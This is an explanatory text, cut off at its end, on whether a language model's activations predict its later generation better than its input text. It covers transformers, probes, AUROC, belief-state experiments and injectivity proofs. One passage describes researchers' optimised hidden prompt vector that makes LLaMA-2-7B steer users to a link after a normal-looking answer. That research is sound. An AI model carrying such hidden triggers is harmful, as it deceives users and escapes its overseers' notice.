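# Do a language model's internal activations predict its later computation better than its input text does? How the tests are designed

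## What are activations, and what counts as predicting later computation?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word. To produce these probabilities, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Because activations exist before the output does, they might help predict what the model will do next, such as which words it will write or whether its answer will be right. Researchers have trained many small predictors on activations to test this. Their results are hard to interpret because one can also predict a good deal from the text, and the model computes its activations from that same text.

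### One prompt through a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studies one called GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion parameters (the trained numbers that stay fixed while the model runs). When given the paper's prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City".

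Before the network runs, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its index in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-J-6B's vocabulary has 50,400 entries. In English, most tokens are roughly words. In other languages, the pieces are often smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. The Madison Square Garden prompt has six tokens if each word is one token.

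The model then looks up each token in a table that holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. This vector is the token's embedding, and in GPT-J-6B it has 4,096 numbers. At this stage, "Garden" gets the same embedding whether the text is about an arena or roses.

Next come the layers, 28 of them in GPT-J-6B. Each layer leaves one vector at each token position, and that vector is the hidden state for that position and layer. A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. Writing $h_i^{l}$ for the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$:

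$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + F_i^{l}$$

Here $A$ is the contribution of a step called attention, and $F$ is the contribution of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. The running sum is usually called the residual stream. Every component reads from it and writes back to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states the consequence as a formal proposition: the residual stream is the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions.

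Attention is the step that moves information between positions. From each hidden state the layer computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "in", it compares the query at "in" with the keys at every position up to and including "in", turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of their textbook, with $d_k$ for the length of the key vectors:

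$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

A real layer runs many such heads side by side and projects their combined output back to the size of the hidden state.

The condition $j \le i$ means that no position can draw on a later one. The hidden states at "Square" are therefore the same whatever text comes after it, and only the last token's hidden states can reflect the whole prompt.

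Activations include the hidden states, the queries, keys and values, and the inner values of the feed-forward networks. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "activations" and "representations" interchangeably. For this six-word prompt, the hidden states alone come to 6 × 28 × 4,096 = 688,128 numbers. In Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta with 126 layers and hidden states of 16,384 numbers, each token adds about two million hidden-state numbers.

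To produce a word, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state at the last token by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. For the context "So long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin give the example probabilities 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

The network's computation for this step ends there, and a separate, very simple procedure picks the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The chosen token is added to the context, and the model runs again. With GPT-J-6B, "New" becomes the seventh token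 and the next run produces "York".

On this second run, the model reuses the keys and values it computed for the six earlier positions, because the hidden states there cannot have changed, and computes only those of the new token. The stored keys and values are called the key-value cache, or KV cache. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) divides the process into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In the decode phase, it handles one new token at a time, appends that token's key and value to the cache at each layer, and compares the new query with every key stored so far. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the computation for each step grows in proportion to the length of the text with a cache, and with the square of the length without one. The text and the cache are all that the model carries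 over from one step to the next.

### Four targets that all go by the name of "the future"

Papers that predict a model's future from its activations can mean rather different things by it.

The nearest later computation to predict is what the model does in later layers at the same token, before it produces a new word. A common tool for studying this is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's. In an example from Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", and decoding successive layers gives "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". Predicting later layers here means using the hidden state that decodes to "jazz" to predict that the model will end at "trumpet". The logit lens is imprecise because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the middle layers weren't trained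 to work with it.

A second target is the hidden state at a later token. Pal and colleagues train a linear map that takes the hidden state at "in" and estimates the last layer's hidden state at the next token, "New", from which the model predicts "York". Before computing that later state, the model emits "New" and takes it back in as input. Under greedy decoding, the choice of "New" follows from the probabilities, but under sampling it also depends on a random draw. That draw happens after the activations at "in" are computed, so they can't contain its result.

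Later computation also includes the model's predictions of later words. The very next word is a trivial case, because the last layer's hidden state at "in" already fixes the probabilities for it, and reading them off amounts to running the model's own final step. The interesting cases begin one token further on, and Pal and colleagues study those. They score their predictions against GPT-J-6B's own output, which is the right standard for studying the model's computation because the model may never have chosen the word a human author wrote next.

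The most distant target is the outcome of the whole generation: whether the final answer is correct, how long the output runs, or which of several options the model picks. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) asks whether one can tell, while a model is reasoning, that its answer will be right. Kirin also cites related work on predicting, before the model writes any of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), whether that reasoning will succeed. The outcome can be hundreds of tokens away; Kirin's main experiments allow up to 448. Unlike the other targets, correctness depends not only on the model but also on an answer key that the model never sees.

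Success on one target implies little about the others. A hidden state could accurately predict the next three words yet contain no information about whether the argument they belong to will reach the correct conclusion.

### Scoring the predictions

When the prediction is a word, the simplest score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the predictor's top choice matches what the model did. Pal and colleagues use a family of such measures called precision@k, which counts a prediction as correct when the predictor's top token is among the k tokens the model rates highest.

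Accuracy ignores how confident the predictor was, and log loss does not. It charges the predictor $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a predictor that put 0.44 on "all" pays 0.82 if "all" comes next, and one that put 0.08 on "that" pays 2.53 if "that" does. Lower is better. (Developers train language models by minimising this same quantity.)

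Hidden states are vectors, so one can measure the distance between the predicted vector and the real one. Pal and colleagues instead decode the predicted vector with the model's own output step and score the resulting words.

The usual measure for yes-or-no outcomes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If the task is to flag wrong answers, AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

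Suppose a predictor scores four answers for how likely they are to be wrong. The two wrong answers score 0.8 and 0.4, and the two right ones score 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives four pairs. The wrong answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, which is three out of four, so the AUROC is 0.75.

For the same four scores, accuracy is only 50% if we predict that answers scoring above 0.5 are wrong and the rest are right. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.75, because the order does not change, but raises the average log loss from 0.54 to 0.73, which is worse than the 0.69 from giving every answer a probability of 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the answers, which is useful when one outcome is rare. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Kirin's model is right about 95% of the time, so a predictor that always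 forecasts success has an accuracy of 95% but an AUROC of 0.5.

### Probes, and why a good score says little by itself

Probes are predictors that researchers train on activations. They are small, often linear, and training them leaves the model unchanged. The researcher runs the model over many texts, saves the hidden states at some layer, and labels each with what the probe should predict. The researcher then fits the probe on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. Kirin likens a probe to a stethoscope because it detects something from outside, and the model doesn't have to use what it detects.

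*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, gives the example of a probe with a performance of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with. A probe is meant to measure how easy something is to decode from the activations, but *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that a large probe may instead learn the task from its training data, in which case a high score reflects the probe's own ability.

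A high score can also rest on superficial features of the data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) gives an example from detecting malicious requests rather than forecasting. A probe on Gemma-3-27b-it, an open model from Google, scored 100.0% on data like its training data but 16.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The researchers suspected that such probes had learned patterns of wording, so they compared them with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, that used only n-grams (short runs of adjacent words). That classifier is an input-level baseline, which is a predictor of the same target that sees only the text or features of it.

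Even a probe that survives such comparisons shows only that activations correlate with a property, not that the model uses that property in its predictions. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing.

The same problem arises in forecasting. Suppose a probe on the hidden states at the end of a question predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75. The probe may be detecting only the question's length and other signs of difficulty, which the hidden states very likely reflect. Long questions tend to be harder, so length alone can predict errors. For example, if the model gets 75 of 100 long questions wrong and 25 of 100 short ones, a rule that predicts an error whenever the question is long also has an AUROC of 0.75. Testing whether the probe has found anything more requires measuring the gain over the baseline, which is the improvement from adding activations to a predictor that already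 uses length.

### The question and its stakes

The question is whether a model's activations at a given point in a text predict its later computation better than the text up to that point does.

Part of the interest is practical, because whoever runs a model would like warning of a failure while they can still stop the model, try again or hand the question to a person. Kirin tests one such use, abstention, in which a system withholds the answers that a probe marks as doubtful. If a predictor that reads only the text gives equally good warning, access to the model's internals adds nothing to the forecast, and anyone who can see the text could build such a predictor.

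The comparison also matters for claims about what happens inside a model. Researchers often cite a successful probe as evidence that a model "plans" its next sentence or "knows" that it is about to fail. Such a probe also bears on the more general view that inference is a system moving through internal states. A high AUROC is not enough to support these claims. If prompt length predicts the failure just as well, the probe's success is no reason to think that the model has an internal estimate of how well it will do.

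## What does it mean to treat inference as a system moving through states?

In dynamical systems theory, a state is a set of numbers that determines what a system does next, given the system's rules. For a frictionless pendulum, the angle and velocity together determine the rest of its swing, so the pair is a state. The angle alone is not a state, because a pendulum that points straight down may be at rest or passing through at full speed. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) give the general form for a system that moves in steps, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$, and call a system deterministic if its current state uniquely determines its future.

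The state-space view treats language model inference as a system whose current internal state determines what it does next, or sums up what matters for it. In a transformer, that state could be the text so far, the KV cache, all the activations together, or a single hidden state. Whether the view is trivial, plausible or false depends on which one we mean.

### The text is already a state

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, write the generation loop as three equations:

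$$\mathbf{x}(t+1) = A\,\mathbf{x}(t) + b\,u(t), \qquad u(t) = \pi(y(t)), \qquad y(t) = \phi(\mathbf{x}(t))$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is a window holding the last $c$ tokens, and $\mathbf{x}(0)$ is the prompt. The network $\phi$ computes $y(t)$ from the window, and $\pi$ picks a token $u(t)$ from $y(t)$. The matrix $A$ shifts every token one place to the left, which drops the oldest, and $b$ puts the new token in the empty last place.

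If the window had room for only six tokens, "Madison Square Garden is located in" would become "Square Garden is located in New" after one step. (Real windows hold thousands of tokens, so a short prompt loses nothing.)

The state in these equations is the text. Liu and colleagues point out that the model has no separate memory and uses the data itself as a scratch pad. The activations are a function of the window, and only the chosen token feeds back from them into the next step. Liu and colleagues reserve the phrase "mental state" for the activations, but they define it formally and say they are not suggesting that the models are sentient.

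The text and the model's weights together are already a complete state. A KV cache doesn't change this, since its contents follow from the same tokens. Anyone who argues that activations predict later computation better than the text does has to start from this fact.

"State-space" is also the name of a family of architectures, the best known of which is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. A Mamba layer stores everything it retains from earlier tokens in a fixed quantity of numbers, which it updates with each token, instead of keeping a growing cache of earlier positions. The state-space view, by contrast, is a claim about how to describe inference in any language model, including transformers.

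### When the visible text reveals the activations

Liu and colleagues ask whether an outside observer could work out a model's internal trajectory from its output. In control theory, a system is observable if its outputs reveal the state it started in, and reconstructible if they reveal its current state.

Their main theorem is that a model of the form above is reconstructible. The proof uses the fact that after $t$ steps, the last $t$ places in the window hold the tokens the model has just emitted, all of which the observer can recover from the output. The observer therefore knows the whole window after $c$ steps, or from the start if they also have the prompt. Running the network on the window then gives every activation, so exactly one trajectory of activations is compatible with a given text.

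The theorem assumes that $\phi$ and $\pi$ are deterministic, which suggests greedy decoding. But the argument also works under sampling if the observer sees the chosen tokens, because a randomly drawn token is as visible as any other.

The result doesn't hold if the model feeds a vector back into itself in place of a token. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this kind are neither observable nor reconstructible. More commonly, the result fails because part of the input is hidden. Companies that offer language models usually place a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see, before the user's text. Two different system prompts can then lead to the same visible words through different activations.

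Liu and colleagues measured how often different hidden prompts produce identical text. They put one of 100 hidden single-token prompts before ordinary sentences and ran two older open models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, with greedy decoding. Even with up to 100 tokens of output, the largest group of hidden prompts that gave identical text made up 35% of the total for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. A user can tell more of the hidden prompts apart by choosing the visible prompt well. In a separate test on GPT-2 with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, a visible prompt optimised for this purpose cut the largest group to about 1%.

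They also built a case in which the difference appears later. The user asks LLaMA-2-7B whether large language models are dangerous. With a harmless hidden prompt, the model defines the term and then describes uses. With a hidden vector they had optimised, it gives the same definition word for word and then tells the user to visit a link. At the end of the definition, the visible text is the same in both runs, so only the activations, which differ, could predict which continuation will follow.

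This result doesn't show that activations predict better than the input text, because the observer saw only part of the input. A fair comparison must give the input-level baseline the system prompt as well as the user's words. If the hidden input is a vector rather than a token, no text can replace it, but such inputs are rare in ordinary use.

### Four claims of rising strength

People who describe inference as movement through states may be claiming quite different things. The author devised the following grouping rather than taking it from the literature.

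1. The determination claim: all the activations at the present step, together with the random draws that sampling will make, fix everything that follows.
2. The summary claim: a small part of the activations, such as one hidden state, sums up what matters for the later computation.
3. The readability claim: a simple probe can extract that summary.
4. The specificity claim: the summary belongs to this particular model, so that a different model reading the same text could not supply it equally well.

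The determination claim is true by construction, because the program that runs the model is a rule $S_{t+1} = F(S_t, r_t)$, where $S_t$ is the activations available to the model at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the random draw. Jaca and colleagues cite work showing that rounding and the way a graphics processor batches its inputs can make the same prompt lead to different computations. The claim still holds if we count these disturbances among the draws. But it gives activations no advantage over the text, because the text, the weights and the same draws also determine the later computation.

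An experiment could refute any of the other three claims. The summary claim fails for a hidden state if the model later has to retrieve information from an earlier position because that hidden state lacks it. The readability claim fails if the information is present but in a form that a simple probe can't extract. The specificity claim fails if another model's activations predict this model's behaviour just as well.

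The summary, readability and specificity claims also depend on the target. A probe that succeeds on one target supports the first two claims for that target only. Testing the specificity claim requires trying a second model.

### What a good summary would contain

In the summary claim, "what matters" can be defined using the theory of optimal prediction: it is the information the past gives about the future. A predictor therefore doesn't need to distinguish two pasts that lead to the same probabilities for every possible future. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) calls the vector that encodes this information the predictive vector, and notes that contexts with the same predictive vector give the same predictions about all future tokens.

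To see how such a summary works, imagine a source that emits a string of 0s and 1s and has two internal conditions, P and Q. In P it emits "1" with probability 0.8, and in Q with probability 0.2. After each digit it stays in the same condition with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Statisticians call such a source a hidden Markov model, and they call P and Q its hidden states. "Latent states" is a safer name here, because P and Q belong to the source of the data, not to a neural network.

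An observer sees only the digits and starts with even odds between P and Q. The first digit is "1". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source was in P when it emitted the digit is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

The source may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in P now is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next digit is also "1" is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. If it is "1", the probability of P rises to 0.919, then falls to 0.835 after allowing for another possible switch. If it is "0", the probability of P falls to 0.416, then rises to 0.433 after the same allowance.

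Researchers call this running probability a belief state, though it doesn't require a mind. The observer updates it using only the previous belief and the new digit, so one number replaces a history of any length. This makes it a state in the dynamical sense, with the incoming digits as outside input.

For sources with more latent states, the belief $\eta$ is a list of probabilities, and one formula does both steps:

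$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a source in latent state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to latent state $j$. Dividing by the denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the result sum to one. In the example, the rows of $T^{(1)}$ are (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.37, 0.13), and dividing these entries by their sum, 0.5, gives (0.74, 0.26), as before.

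In this example the belief carries exactly the same information as the prediction for the next digit, since one can compute either from the other. With other sources, the belief can carry more. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But "01" can only be the fixed part of the cycle, so the digit after next is certain to be 0. After "10", the chance that the digit after next is 0 is only 0.25. A predictor that kept only its forecast for the next digit would lose this difference.

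### Looking for belief states in trained networks

A neural network trained to predict the next token need not contain belief states in a readable form. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers do, using networks small enough and data simple enough that they knew the right answer. Their networks had four layers, hidden states of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens.

The data for the main experiment came from a source called Mess3, which has three latent states and three possible tokens. A belief about which state the source is in consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle. The points that an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues computed the correct belief for every possible input and recorded the trained network's hidden state on the same input. They then fitted a linear probe, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant)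 from the hidden state to the belief.

The map reproduced the fractal when applied to the last layer's hidden states. It did about as well when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not just an artifact of a flexible fit. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

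However, Mess3 is a weaker test than the picture suggests. Its token A has a probability of about 0.77 from one latent state and 0.11 from each of the other two, and the other tokens follow the same pattern. The next-token probabilities alone therefore determine the belief, so a network that predicts the next token well must have that information. The experiment also shows that an affine map is enough to read the belief from the network's activations. This doesn't follow from good prediction alone, because the output step works with the logarithms of the probabilities.

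Shai and colleagues' other source, RRXOR, emits two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It is more telling because an observer can be in 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. The researchers could not read the beliefs from any single layer, including the last, but they could read them from the hidden states of all layers at one position taken together. Distances between next-digit predictions accounted for only about 31% of the variation in distances between the beliefs they read out, so the network had kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later digits.

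This result partly supports the summary claim. In a toy transformer, the activations at one token position together summed up what mattered for the whole future, but no single hidden state did.

#### Classical and non-classical sources

*What Arranges Features in Activation Space?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, extends the approach to other networks and data sources. It compares transformers with three kinds of recurrent network, a plain one and two refinements, the GRU and the LSTM. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and passes a fixed-size vector forward. The first of the three data sources is an ordinary hidden Markov model. No hidden Markov model with finitely many latent states can generate the second, but a small quantum system can. The third has a compact mathematical description, though no finite quantum system can generate it. In every case,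 a single affine map recovered the correct predictive state from the activations, and the fit was far better than for the states of finite-order Markov models, which remember only a fixed number of recent tokens.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) report a closely matching experiment in detail in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. They trained the same four architectures on four sources, using contexts of eight tokens. Each network had four layers, with 64 numbers per layer at each position. The probe read all the layers at the last position. They chose a Markov model of order three as the rival description. With four possible tokens, this model has 4³ = 64 states, one for each combination of the last three tokens. This matches the 64 numbers each layer has at a position.

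To score the fit, they computed how similar each pair of contexts was according to the theory and according to the probe's output, and then measured the agreement with R², which is 1 when the agreement is perfect. For the transformer and the LSTM they found:

| Source | Compact description | R² for the compact description | R² for the order-3 Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Hidden Markov model with three latent states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
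| Bloch Walk | One quantum bit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Three-dimensional, neither classical nor quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Untrained networks of the same design gave a much worse fit. The networks were ordinary and ran on ordinary computers, and the word "quantum" refers only to the most compact model of the data.

These figures are good evidence that training produced a compact predictive state rather than a list of the last few tokens. They don't show whether activations are better predictors than the text, because the order-3 Markov model only gave the probe a different target to predict from the same activations. An input-level baseline would have to predict the same belief states from the eight tokens. That is easy here, because anyone who knows the source can use the update formula to calculate every belief exactly.

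#### One state for all architectures?

Riechers and colleagues found largely the same geometry in all four architectures and argue that it reflects the statistics of the data, not the design of the network. If so, the result is evidence against the specificity claim, because any network that has learned the source well would have the same predictive state.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies networks that predict the moves of a walker on a grid. The best possible prediction depends only on where the walker is relative to its target and how much time it has left. The transformer's first attention block extracted this information, and its later layers used it to predict the next step. Recurrent networks predicted equally well but did not isolate the information in a separate stage. So two networks can make the same predictions but differ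 in where they hold the information those predictions depend on and how accessible it is.

Applying this to a large language model requires caution. Shai and colleagues note that their sources use only two or three distinct tokens, while real vocabularies exceed 50,000, and that real models are not optimal predictors. Nobody knows the correct belief state for English, so nobody can fit a probe to it. The source also changes once a model starts to generate, because the later words come from the model itself. They reflect its mistakes and tendencies, and a second network trained only on human writing might predict them less well.

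### A state spread over the whole context

Most probes in this field read one hidden state, usually the one at the latest token. Jaca and colleagues argue that a single hidden state can't adequately capture the model's full state. They define the full state as the hidden states at every position in the context window, because attention draws on all of them when the model computes the next hidden state. They compare language models to delay systems, in which the next step depends on a stretch of the past as well as the present.

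Their evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They added a tiny random vector to the embeddings of a prompt and let the model continue with greedy decoding. Then they repeated the run with a slightly different vector and compared the two. In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs began with the same words. While the words matched, the distance between the runs' latest hidden states could even shrink. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly.

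Something in the activations must have preserved the difference while the words were identical. To find out what, Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to a sliding window of recent tokens. With a window of one token, where no position can use information from another, the runs never separated. They also stayed together with windows of intermediate size, because the disturbed prompt was no longer in the window once identical words had filled it. With windows large enough to still include the prompt, the runs separated again after a delay, which showed that the difference had been preserved at the earlier positions.

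With ordinary tokens as input, two runs that share all their text also share their activations, apart from rounding. The identical stretch is an exception because the disturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, so the activations appear to predict something that the text cannot. The hidden vector that Liu and colleagues used is the same kind of exception.

The argument is a sound objection to treating one hidden state as the complete state, and it follows from how attention works even without the experiment. A transformer can leave information about a name at its position in the first paragraph and retrieve it when processing a later sentence. Shai and colleagues had suggested that optimal prediction requires all the relevant information to be present across the layers at each position, but their theorem was for recurrent networks, and they offered the transformer version only as a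 plausible analogue.

The objection weakens the summary claim less, because that claim is only that one hidden state holds enough information to predict a particular target. Jaca and colleagues found that distances between single hidden states were noisy and poorly related to differences in meaning. However, their distances include every direction in the vector, while a trained probe can use just the few that matter for its target. Their results on diverging runs also come from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters.

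Jaca and colleagues also suggest that the model does not encode the distant future of its text in advance but determines it during generation, because a tiny disturbance can completely change the text that follows. This is a reason to expect probes to do badly at predicting exact words far ahead. It is a weaker reason to expect them to do badly at predicting outcomes, because two runs can use different words throughout and still arrive at the same answer.

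## Can activations hold anything the input text does not?

Once training has fixed a model's weights, its activations are a function of the text it reads, so they can't contain information about the model's later computation that the text lacks. A small probe on the activations may still predict that computation better than an equally small predictor that reads the text, because a predictor can't always use all the information in its input.

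### The data-processing inequality

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty by the lowest average log loss that any predictor could reach. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a fair coin flip carries 1 bit of uncertainty. Let $Y$ be the thing to predict, such as whether the model's answer will be right. Its entropy $H(Y)$ is the lowest average loss for a predictor that sees nothing, and the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest for a predictor that sees $X$. The predictor may be any function at all, however expensive. The mutual information is the reduction in loss from seeing $X$:

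$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Now let $X$ be the text up to some position and $A = g(X)$ the activations that the model computes from it. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(A;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The best text predictor is at least as good as the best activation predictor. For any predictor that takes activations as input, we can build another that computes those activations from the text and then applies the first predictor to them. Both make the same predictions, so they have the same loss. For GPT-J-6B, the text predictor built this way would contain a full copy of GPT-J-6B, which the definition permits.

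### Do activations lose any of the text?

The inequality allows activations to carry less information than the text. That would happen if two different texts led to exactly the same activations and to different futures. A function that never maps two inputs to the same output is called injective. If the map from text to activations is injective, the activations determine the text, and the inequality becomes an equality. (Liu and colleagues' reconstruction theorem runs the other way, from the text to the activations.)

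For all the activations together, this is nearly trivial, because they include the embedding of every token. It is much less obvious for the last layer's hidden state at the last token, which is a single vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that even this map is almost surely injective, which means injective with probability one over the random choice of the initial weights. Their theorem has these conditions:

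- The model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and every layer has at least one attention head.
- The vocabulary and the maximum length of the text are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that rules out kinks and jumps.
- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
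- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the full data or on batches.

The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, in the way that a curve has no area. The first case is ruled out because some weights separate the two texts, for example by making an attention head focus on the first token where they differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two texts the same hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues then show that a gradient step can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't make the hidden states coincide either. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the result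 holds for all of them.

The smoothness condition is realistic, since all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use real-analytic activation functions in their feed-forward networks. A designer could still break injectivity on purpose, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding.

They also looked for collisions in six trained models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. In another test, they put 10,000 different passages before the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was "dog" every time, but the last-token hidden states were all distinct. A hidden state can therefore keep traces of earlier text that do not affect the next word.

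#### What finite precision changes

The theorem assumes that weights and activations are real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to the hidden states of every layer and notes that the proof does not cover low-precision training or the clipping of weights or gradients. Von Strauss tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at the models' normal 16-bit precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits per number. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but they had not rounded the hidden states.

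A count also shows that the result can't hold for one hidden state over all long texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible hidden states, so some texts must have the same hidden state. But almost all texts of that length are gibberish, so the count doesn't show that any two realistic prompts do.

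#### Getting the text back out

If the activations determine the text, we should be able to recover the text from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which works from left to right. At each position, it appends candidate tokens to the text recovered so far, runs the model, and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the observed one. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. Recovering the text from the last hidden state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

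Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a variant that adjusts a continuous embedding until the hidden states match, then picks a token. On 10-token prompts, it recovered 66.9% of the texts exactly, at about 15 seconds per token. With more search steps and more candidate tokens, it recovered 97.5%, at about 27 seconds per token. The hidden states contained the same information in both settings, so the improvement came from the additional search.

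If the map is injective, $I(A;Y) = I(X;Y)$, and an unlimited text predictor ties with an unlimited activation predictor. If it isn't, the text predictor ties or wins. But inputs with equal information can differ in how useful they are to a limited predictor. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) note in *Conditional probing* that assigning each sentence a unique arbitrary integer preserves all the information in the sentences. A small classifier would probably predict little from those integers.

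### When the baseline sees less than the model read

The tie assumes that the text predictor is given all of the model's input. Suppose a hidden system prompt requires French answers in half of all conversations and English answers in the other half, and the user's message carries 0 bits about which language is required. The activations depend on the system prompt too, so they can carry the full 1 bit. Giving the text predictor the system prompt restores the tie.

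The same thing happens, less obviously, when a researcher uses features of the text instead of the text itself. Prompt length and word counts leave out most of the text, so activations can contain information that these features lack, even though the full text contains all of it. A baseline also lacks information if its text ends a few tokens before the point where the researcher reads the activations.

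Activations aren't strictly a function of the text if someone alters the embeddings, as Jaca and colleagues did, or if rounding varies with the batch. When two next tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding error can determine which one the model outputs, and only the activations would show that error. Rounding is therefore an exception to the inequality's premise, but it gives little reason to expect a large advantage for a probe, because it adds only numerical noise.

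### Sampling limits both sides

An unlimited predictor could reach a loss of zero under greedy decoding but not under sampling, because neither the text nor the activations contain the later random draws.

Suppose that a researcher runs a model many times from an identical prefix, and 70% of the runs end in a correct answer. At the end of the prefix, all the runs have the same text and (rounding aside) the same activations. Any predictor must therefore give them all the same probability. The best choice is 0.7, and the average loss is then

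$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 = 0.881 \text{ bits}$$

No predictor can do better, whether it reads text or activations.

Sampling also caps AUROC. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with a 10% chance of a wrong answer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. Even a perfect predictor can only identify which kind each question is, because the rest is chance. Five sixths of the wrong answers come from hard questions, and nine fourteenths of the right answers come from easy ones. The chance that a random wrong answer comes from a hard question and a random right answer comes from an easy one is 5/6 × 9/14 = 0.536. Pairs from the same kind of question are ties, which make up 0.405 of all pairs and count half, so the AUROC is 0.536 + 0.202 = 0.738. A probe with an AUROC of 0.74 could do no better on this data, although the same score might be mediocre on data with less random outcomes.

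The cap loosens as generation continues. Each draw becomes a visible token, and the text and the activations then both reflect it.

### Usable information

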